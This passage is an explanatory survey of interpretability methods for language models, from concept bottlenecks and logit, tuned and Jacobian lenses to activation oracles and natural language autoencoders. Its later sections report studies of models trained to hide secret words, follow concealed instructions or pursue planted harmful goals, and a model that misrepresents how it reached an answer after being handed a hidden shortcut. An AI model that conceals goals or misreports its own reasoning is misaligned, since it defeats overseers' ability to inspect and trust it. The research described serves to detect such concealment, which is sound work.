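Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their published case studies from these successes. More people can now check such results. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making the graphs on open-weight models, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced replications and extensions by researchers at five organizations.

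### Models that must decide through named concepts

A developer can instead build a model that has to base its decision on named concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network scores a fixed set of concepts, and a second part predicts the label from those scores. If the second part is a weighted sum, each concept's contribution is its score times its weight. Training requires examples labeled with the concepts as well as the answers.

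*Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes CLARITY, a model that combines this with word selection. It picks passages from the input, maps them to concepts and predicts from the concepts alone. A user can correct either the selected passages or the concepts. In the refund case, someone could see that the concept *late request* was active, switch it off and check whether the decision changed. Bailleux and colleagues report competitive accuracy.

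Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, bring the idea to a general language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to annotate over a trillion tokens of training text. Between the transformer and the final step that scores possible tokens, they inserted a module that splits each token's score into contributions:

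score = Σ (contribution of each concept) + remainder

Suppose the score for refusing is 2.2, the sum of +3.0 from *late request*, −1.2 from *damaged goods* and a remainder of +0.4. Removing *late request* should lower the score by 3.0, to −0.8. Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it predicts the effect of such a change to within a set tolerance (agreement) and if training has prepared the model for the altered state (validity). For concepts, agreement is exact because the contributions add up to the score, and edits count as valid if they stay within ranges seen in training. For words, Steerling-8B was trained to generate text by filling in hidden tokens, so a message with "45 days ago" masked is a familiar kind of input. This avoids much of the difficulty that deletion tests have with ordinary models.

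Neither condition guarantees that a concept's name is right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. In the refund model, *late request* might partly encode casual writing. Removing the concept would still change the score by exactly the predicted amount, but the rationale would omit one of the reasons. Madsen and colleagues therefore add separate requirements that labels describe their concepts accurately and that the concepts account for a sufficient share of the prediction. The module also sits after the transformer, so its contributions do not explain how the earlier layers detected that the request was late.

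The concept module seems to reduce accuracy only modestly. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the benchmark average of similar-sized open models that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models had more training, so the gap does not isolate the module's effect. A better comparison is between models trained with and without the module on equal computing power, across a thousandfold range. The module slightly reduced performance, but the reduction did not grow with scale, and more of the predictions went through the concepts in larger models. But a company that wants to explain the model it already uses would have to retrain or replace it.

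### Neurons or dictionaries?

In late 2026 several researchers argued that ordinary models are readable enough without a dictionary. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, it estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's output, since positive and negative values can mean different things. By contrast, the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons that come to detect related patterns during training, such as one that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure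 depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests descriptions of neurons more directly. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text that almost fits the description. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing strong activations could have repaired. This test is stronger than correlation because a description has to capture what the rest of the model uses from the neuron.

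A description of when a neuron fires can omit what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that promotes the name "John" both in a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its automatic description does not mention "John". They also found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons work about as well as trained methods for steering a model, which means adding a vector to its activations during a run. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

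A rationale made of readable neurons may still be long. Tigges and colleagues found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These neurons are needed to preserve the model's predictions in general, and a particular decision may depend on far fewer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. It also traced the path from city to state to capital through small sets of neurons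 and changed the answer by steering them, so the two-step account of the Dallas example does not depend on a learned dictionary.

The direct comparisons conflict. Arora and colleagues found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAEs, whereas Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders gave substantially better combinations of accuracy, sparsity and readability than neurons did. Different ways of selecting neurons may explain part of the disagreement. Ameisen and colleagues kept every neuron above a fixed activation level, while Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the output. The transcoders produced short lists of active features, averaging 88 per token in the 18-layer model and 235 in Haiku, but they also introduced the reconstruction errors.

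Dictionaries can also shorten a path by merging steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features at the first layer, which made the graph easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph left out. If the original model works that way, the shorter explanation is less faithful.

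There is good evidence that dictionaries find concepts the model uses. Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread found SAE features for parts such as eyes. These features respond both to text and to faces drawn with typed characters or graphics code, and they appeared in models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5. Steering some of them turned typed frowns into smiles. But this does not show that a dictionary is the only correct way to divide up an activation. Madsen and colleagues cite findings that SAEs trained from different random starting points learned different features, and that random baselines matched trained SAEs on some standard tests.

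The choice of test texts affects both approaches. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that how legible neurons look depends on the prompts used to study them. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on the unusual input that causes a harmful decision.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term focus on decomposing models into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety within 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly.

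## Can activations be read as words without training a reader?

The last step of every language model already turns a vector into words, by producing next-token probabilities. "Lens" methods apply that step, or a corrected version of it, to activations from the middle of the network. Unlike SAE features, the results don't need to be named, because every score already belongs to a token.

### Applying the last step early

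The blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and called it the logit lens, after the raw scores, or logits, that a model computes before converting them into probabilities. For an activation h,

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the model's own output matrix (one row per token), and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In the largest GPT-2, this turns 1,600 unlabeled numbers into a ranking of 50,257 tokens.

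The rankings often looked like early drafts of the model's answer. In one text, "an aut" was followed by "oregressive", but an earlier layer's top guess was "oreceptor". After "model with 175", the top guess was "million" before it changed to a comma, while the actual next word was "billion".

A network could rotate its activations at every layer and still compute the same outputs, but the logit lens would then return gibberish. According to nostalgebraist, the lens works anyway because each layer only adds an update to a running total, and because training penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. Both tend to keep the vectors in the same coordinates across layers, but they don't guarantee it. In the earliest layers of GPT-2, the lens sometimes produced nonsense such as "Garland".

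Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens did worse on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where it failed to give plausible predictions. On one passage, it showed nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. They attributed this to representational drift, in which different layers represent the same feature differently. Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, replacing h in the formula with Ah + b. Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b to match the readout as closely as possible to the model's final prediction.

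The tuned lens predicts the output much better from early layers, but that is a questionable goal when we want the reasons for the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested it on a question where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". From 38% of the way through the network, the tuned lens's top word was "red", which crowded out "Mars". In the first third of the network, nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input. For the kettle message, a lens like this might return "refuse" at layer after layer, but the shop already knows about the refusal.

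### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, proposed a different correction. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures what happens to the model's later states when an activation changes slightly. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes as one number in the earlier activation changes. For each layer ℓ, they average these tables:

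J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix. The derivatives are averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, because those from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to output a word with how it uses the concept in that prompt. Averaging isolates the general tendency. Because t′ includes later positions, the lens also picks up words that the model might output later.

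A two-number example shows what the correction does. Suppose the output row for "refund" is (1, 0), the row for "late" is (0, 1), and a middle layer's activation is (3, 1). The logit lens gives "refund" a score of 3 and "late" a score of 1. But if the remaining layers swap the two numbers on average, J_ℓh_ℓ is (1, 3), so the corrected scores are 1 for "refund" and 3 for "late".

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), written publicly at Anthropic's request, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explains why derivatives should work better than a trained map. A trained map learns what usually appears at the last layer given a certain activation, including everything later layers infer from it. A derivative measures the effect of making a concept very slightly stronger. That change is too small to set off further inferences, so the readout stays closer to what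 the activation currently contains.

The main experiment tests whether the words found in the activations affect the answer. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and *spider* appears in the J-lens at middle layers although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction in the activation. The researchers measured how far the activation pointed along the directions for *spider* and *ant*, swapped the two amounts, and changed nothing else. The model then answered "6". Over 50 questions with a hidden step, replacing the hidden word with a random one from the same category produced the answer matching the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

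Swapping the hidden step (*spider* for *ant*) took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer (*8* for *6*). If the *spider* direction simply contained some *8*, so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth. Nanda replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and finds this argument persuasive, though on some of his prompts the two swaps worked about equally well.

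The J-lens captures only a small part of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each hidden step by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. Combinations of up to 25 J-lens directions accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance in these vectors. Yet swapping that part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the rest did so on 28%. The J-lens therefore seems to find a part of the activation that is unusually important for this sort of reasoning.

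The J-lens may not work in every model. The LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it ranked the correct answer worse than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. Fitting it on 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference. Ranking the final answer is a poor test, because in Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens was the best of the three lenses at finding hidden steps even though it was the worst at predicting the next token. But the post reports that the J-lens also did worse on the task that its theory favored. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the structure they found depends on model size.

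### Cleaner readouts from early layers

J-lens readouts were mostly noise in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or they do contain such content and the lens can't read it.

Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, suspected that the J-lens itself was at fault, since computing a Jacobian means working backward from the last layer, and errors can build up along the way. The R-lens uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. It treats the rescaling factor in each normalization step as a constant, does much the same for the nonlinear part of each MLP, and splits the credit evenly where an MLP multiplies two signals together. It is otherwise the same as the J-lens.

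For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 14. On "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens direction for a hidden step lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction. The R-lens's advantage in finding hidden steps grew with model size. It was absent in the smallest models and largest in the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. So at least some of the noise in the early layers came from the J-lens itself.

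The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced in *Circuits Updates*, addresses noise in the average itself. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. It also uses the R-lens rules and filters out spurious words afterward. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds hidden steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but their announcement gives no figures.

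### Letting the model describe its own activation

All of these lenses return single tokens. Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes (by Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues) and SelfIE (by Haozhe Chen and colleagues), get whole phrases by using the model itself as the reader. Applied to the kettle message, the procedure would go like this:

1. Run the refund model on the message and save the activation at its last token, say at layer 20.
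2. Write a new prompt that doesn't mention kettles or refunds, such as "Describe the following in one sentence: X".
3. Run the same model on the new prompt, but overwrite the activation at "X" with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue. It might write "a customer asking for money back after the deadline".

The model's only inputs are the new prompt and one inserted vector, so anything specific about refunds in its answer should come from the vector. The method needs no training, and the answer can express a relation such as "after the deadline", which a list of tokens can't.

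The weakness is that a language model will continue almost any prompt fluently, whether or not it can use the vector. If the saved activation encoded only *refund request*, the model might still add "after the deadline" because refund disputes are often about deadlines. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites evidence from *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) that familiar word associations can override what the inserted activation carries. High benchmark scores are only weak evidence that these methods read the activation, since some of the questions can be answered from the original input alone.

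### Concepts that need several tokens

Gong and colleagues wanted phrases without that risk. In their example, the prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. Llama-3.1-8B should represent the concept of a black hole before it answers "event horizon", but the J-lens can show only "black", ranked eighth, which could equally be the start of "black coffee".

The Concept Lens method generates candidate phrases and then checks them. To generate them, it gives the model the original prompt and a highly ranked token, such as "black", and the model proposes completions. To check "black hole", it tells the model to keep that concept in mind and then read "The capital of France is Paris." The activations on that sentence, minus their usual values, give a vector for *black hole*. Concept Lens passes this vector and the original activation through the lens, then scores the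 phrase by how closely their directions match.

In one check of the method, the researchers used 500 words that are single tokens in all five models tested, so each word already had a J-lens direction to compare with. They split each word in two, such as "air" and "port", and built a vector from the pieces. Of the 500 directions, the one closest to this vector was the right one for 98.0% to 99.8% of the words. Using only the first piece, or averaging the two, gave the right one for at most 66.8%.

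The other check tests whether the scores depend on the original activation. The model reads the prompt while it proposes phrases, and when given the right first token, it completed the intended concept 89.9% of the time, so a convincing phrase could come entirely from the text. The researchers therefore kept the candidate phrases and their vectors fixed and swapped in the activation from a paired prompt that required a different concept. The ranking shifted toward that concept, so the scores do depend on the activation.

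On 2,400 prompts with a hidden multi-token step, Concept Lens ranked the intended phrase in its top 10 in 36.6% of cases with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, averaged over the five models. The Template Lens, an earlier extension by Gurnee and colleagues that uses a fixed list of phrases, did so in 21.7%. Most failures came from the guessing stage. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, it reached the top 10 in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and lens. Some of the remaining misses may not be errors, because a model can answer a question without taking the intended step.

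### From a list of words to a reason

A lens might return *late*, *refund*, *cracked*, *loyal* and *refuse* for the kettle message. The model could have refused because the request was late, despite the cracked lid, or because it doubted the story about the lid and ignored the date, and the list fits both explanations equally well. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own example, where a readout of *spider*, *legs* and *eight* doesn't show how the three are connected. The scores measure how strongly an activation favors saying a word, not whether the concept counted for or against the decision.

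Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two versions of a puzzle, one of which contradicted itself. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both. For the contradictory version, Concept Lens ranked *contradiction between the statements* highly. That phrase would be useful to an investigator, but it doesn't explain why the model answered anyway.

A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the output. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, *Spanish* appeared in the J-lens about equally often whatever the task. Swapping it for *French* changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the question was about a famous author in the passage's language. But after the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Conversely, a model can use information that doesn't appear in the readout. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines,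 it broke them in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, but numbers appeared in the readout only when the question was how long a line was.

Swaps can resolve some of these cases, one word at a time, but a failed swap is hard to interpret. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the matching answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and they worked poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the part of the activation that the lens reads, or stores them along directions that don't match the lens's directions for number words.

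## How are language models trained to answer questions about activations?

Patchscopes and SelfIE use a model that was not trained on inserted activations. Researchers can instead train a model to answer questions about activations. They need correct answers for this training, but nobody can tell what a list of 4,000 numbers means by reading it.

### Hidden instructions as an answer key

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, avoided this problem by using instructions that determine the answers. They give a target model an instruction, such as to write formally, followed by a user's message. They save the model's activations and pass them to a second model, the decoder, with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The decoder doesn't see the instruction as text, and it is trained to give the answer that fits the instruction. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*,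 a commercial language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers, so nobody had to label activations by hand.

Some training examples use activations from the instruction itself. Others use only activations from the user's message and the reply, so the decoder has to rely on information that attention carried from the instruction to these later positions.

The answer key records what the model was told, which may differ from what affected its reply. A decoder trained this way might correctly report that the refund model has a 30-day rule even if the model refused the kettle request for being casually written.

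### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the idea to a reader for questions of any kind. In most of their experiments, an activation oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then one placeholder token per activation, then the question. As the oracle processes the prompt, the software adds each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, near the start of the network:

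h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h, then adds it to h. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 20), then h′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). A v of (0, 2) would give the same result. Rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors from different layers without adjustment, but it discards any information in a vector's length. Pan and colleagues had replaced h with v. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at the same layer, activations grew about 100,000-fold during training.

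The training mixture has about a million examples. In 64,000 of them, the oracle answers questions about hidden instructions from the LatentQA data. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this statement true?", built from seven existing datasets. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and predicts the words just before or after it.

The answers for this last task come from the text itself, as in ordinary language model pretraining, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like from web pages and conversations. The oracle must learn to extract what the activations encode about the surrounding text, such as its topic or who is speaking. The smaller question sets then train it to answer questions with this information. But because the oracle is trained heavily to recover nearby text, a correct answer may only paraphrase the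 input (text inversion).

Training is cheap. An oracle for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B took about 10 hours on one H100, a standard data center chip.

### Secret words and hidden goals

The main tests used models that researchers had trained to withhold specific information. Twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about one word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, and the word did not appear in the prompt. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier technique that used the model's internals, based on the logit lens, named it 4% of the time. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B followed coded instructions it had learned not to reveal. The oracle recovered them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier technique.

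Investigators could also try to get the secret without looking inside the model, by having it complete a sentence beginning "The secret is". The oracle outperformed the best such method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

To test the oracle on hidden goals, Karvonen and colleagues trained six models to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They ran each model and its original version on a harmless request for a joke, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and asked the oracle to describe the difference. An agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both models, read the descriptions and guessed what the training had changed. Its guesses scored an average of 2 out of 5, about the same as with a specialized technique and slightly better than without access to activations.

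A score of 2 means that the agent roughly identified the topic, such as finance, but didn't notice anything wrong with the advice. The agent may have been unable to score higher because only one of the six models often behaved badly outside its topic. The test therefore shows that an oracle can help identify what a model was trained on, but it provides little evidence about whether an oracle can expose a harmful goal.

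More varied training data generally helped. Across 12 combinations of model and test, the full mixture gave the best result in 10 and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Part of the benefit came from variety itself. With the total held at 400,000 examples, an oracle trained with 60% of them on predicting nearby text did better on most tests than one trained only on questions. Training on the full million examples improved results further.

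Some tasks remained hard despite the varied training data. In one test, models had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle received activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. For the open-weight models, its accuracy on questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. The models themselves answered such questions correctly more than 80% of the time. The training method seems to work on other models too. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to Qwen2.5-7B and reports 84% to 93% accuracy on three kinds of yes-or-no question absent from training.

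Results also depend heavily on which activations the oracle receives. An oracle trained only on the LatentQA data scored 4.4% on the secret-word task when given the whole sequence of activations and 21.6% when given one well-chosen activation. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B named the secret word 6% of the time using activations from halfway through the network and 41% of the time using those from three-quarters of the way through. Researchers can tune these choices when they know the secret, but an investigator looking for an unknown one can't.

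### Answering through a short list of concepts

An oracle gives an answer without showing what in the activations led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed this by making every answer pass through a list of concepts. An encoder scores each activation a against 32,768 learned directions and sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero:

concepts(a) = Top16(W · a + b)

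The decoder is a copy of the target model with some extra trained weights. It receives a question and a re-encoded version of these scores, but not the original activations. The encoder can't tailor the list to a particular question because it never receives one.

The encoder and decoder first train together on web text, in passages of 48 tokens. The target model reads the first 32, the encoder compresses the activations from tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder predicts the last 16. Training minimizes

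loss = −Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, concepts)

where sₜ is the t-th token of that last part. The encoder then stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its users, such as whether they are married. Whereas an SAE learns features that reconstruct an activation, this training favors concepts that help predict what comes next. Since the decoder predicts the actual text and not the target model's output, a concept could be useful to it even if the target model makes no use of it.

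The decoder's answers also can't reflect concepts that the encoder drops. If *late request* ranks 5th for an activation of the refund model and *casual writing* ranks 17th, the encoder keeps *late request* and drops *casual writing*, even if the casual writing caused the refusal. The list of concepts can still be long, because the limit of 16 applies to each token, so a 20-token message can activate up to 320 concepts.

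Huang and colleagues tested the concept decoder on Llama-3.1-8B. On questions about users' gender and age, which they had left out of the question training, it eventually matched a LatentQA decoder that read the full activations. They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, and used each method to answer what the assistant was thinking about. When the request was disguised as a dream, the concept decoder identified the dangerous action in 50% of cases, while every other method managed less than 30%. With a different jailbreak, removing the bottleneck that limits the decoder to 16 concepts more than tripled its success rate.

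In another test, the model received the answer to a hard question about prime numbers, described as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoders revealed the hint far more often than the model did. The best results again came from removing the bottleneck, but this also removes the list that lets people check an answer.

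A reader can use the list of active concepts to check whether any of them support an answer. Llama often makes errors with decimals, such as calling 9.11 greater than 9.9. When asked what non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Both results are consistent with earlier work, which found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects such errors.

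The evidence about refusals is weaker. When Llama refuses a dangerous request, it usually cites the user's safety, but in about half of 50 cases the decoder gave legal liability as the reason. A concept whose description mentions "legal or formal contexts" was among the most active in 48 of the 50. That description also covers periods and references to future events, so the concept may be active on many prompts that have nothing to do with liability. The question to the decoder was "Is the assistant more concerned about the user or itself?", which already suggests self-interest as a possible motive.

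### How a question can prompt its own answer

If an investigator asks an oracle, "Did the model refuse because the refund request was late?", the oracle may answer yes because late requests are often refused, whatever the activation contains. An open question such as "Why did the model refuse?" doesn't suggest a reason, but it may not get a useful answer.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, measured the effect of wording with a simple puzzle. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Qwen3-8B usually says to walk, although the car has to be there. Jo gave an oracle activations from 16 runs, taken at the point where the model was writing this recommendation, and changed only the question:

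| Question to the oracle | Runs in which it said "walk" |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

With the first wording, an investigator would have concluded that the activations contained no answer, even though the model was writing one at that moment. The third wording works better but makes the oracle choose even when the activations contain nothing relevant. On activations from unrelated prompts, about recipes and philosophy for example, it answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases. "Drive" is therefore weak evidence, and "walk" is stronger evidence because it goes against the oracle's default. Just before the model wrote its recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, including 5 of the 6 in which the model then answered "drive". Jo treats these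 results as preliminary because the samples are small. They also come from only one puzzle and one model.

Defaults like this can also make an oracle look worse than it is. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, one oracle's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" was larger for a flattering case than for an ordinary one 83% of the time. Comparing scores across many cases removes a constant bias, but it doesn't help someone with only one decision to explain.

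The order of the options in a question can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asks again with the options reversed and averages the results. Huang and colleagues also found that their decoder was sensitive to phrasing in the jailbreak tests. They tried three questions and reported the result from the best one for each method and jailbreak, so their figures apply only when the investigator has found a good question.

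### Confident inventions

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports tests of the published oracles on new tasks. In one test, the target model received arithmetic problems, and the oracle had to predict the answer before the model wrote it. The numbers 10 and 12 came up for every problem, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. In another, the target model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, and the oracle described arranging the letters of "BANANA". It identified the right kind of problem but made up the details. Many other answers were too general to be wrong, and a judge model rated 49.4% of the responses in one set as vague or generic.

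Karvonen and colleagues warned that their oracles often answer when they have little basis for an answer, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty. Asking an oracle for its confidence doesn't help. In one example from Torrielli and colleagues, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect guess at the secret word "blue". Across all the samples for that oracle, its average stated confidence was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

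Asking the question repeatedly works better. When Torrielli and colleagues sampled 20 answers, the most common one made up 75% of the samples in the correct case and 10% in the incorrect one. Accuracy was highest when they supplied 20 candidate words and compared the probabilities the oracle gave each one. Extracting a rationale this way would require listing the possible reasons in advance, and the method would still pick one if the true reason were missing.

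### Attempts to build better oracles

Training an oracle on the suspect model itself can make it worse at revealing what that model hides. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested this with models that hid a secret word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models hiding a different word did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a model hiding the same word did so 35% of the time. A probe could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to name it. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was always present in training and never the right answer.

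Bauer and colleagues changed the training data instead. They argued that many LatentQA questions are about details that an activation may not contain, which teaches an oracle to guess or answer vaguely. To replace these questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also replaced web text with the target model's own writing, supplied activations from five neighboring layers, and doubled the strength of the injected vectors.

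They built AObench, a set of 11 tests, to measure the effect. Some test whether the oracle can state a fact, such as a secret word or the answer the model would give if interrupted. Others check whether the oracle's statements are specific, or whether it makes up details. One supplies activations from identical words in different contexts and checks whether the answers change, as they should if the oracle reads more than the words.

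The average score rose from 0.244 with the original recipe to 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores 0. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, the largest single increase. The specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, and the stronger injection raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. But Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability "marginal" and see the main benefit as ease of use. The new oracles still invent details frequently, and the language models that grade open answers are unreliable.

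Filtering by agreement reduces invented answers but discards most cases. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least 8 of 10 samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles on narrow tasks, such as predicting particular facts about a model's reasoning. These oracles consistently matched simple probes but never clearly beat them. The researchers expect larger gains from better pretraining. Their favored candidate is the natural language autoencoder, which learns to describe activations without any questions.

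## How does a natural language autoencoder describe an activation?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. A description scores well if the reconstructed activation is close to the original. An NLA can train without questions because the original activation is the target.

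Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). Chalnev had independently described nearly the same design in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (March 2026).

### From activation to text and back

Suppose an investigator wants a description of the refund model's activation at the last token of the kettle message. Software saves the activation from one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the network. The verbalizer is a copy of the refund model with further training. Its prompt contains an instruction to write four or five short snippets describing a vector, and a special token that marks the vector's place. The software replaces that token's initial vector, called its embedding, with the saved activation. The verbalizer then writes its description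 without receiving the message.

For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale up the activation so that its norm is much larger than a typical embedding's. A norm near the 75th percentile for activations at the same layer worked reasonably well. They suspect that a vector with a large norm passes through the first layers almost unchanged and so reaches later layers that can interpret it.

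The reconstructor is another copy of the refund model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description, computes an activation at the last token of its own prompt, multiplies this activation by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that the network's state after reading a description lies in a different region from its state after reading the original text, and that the matrix and vector map the first region to the second.

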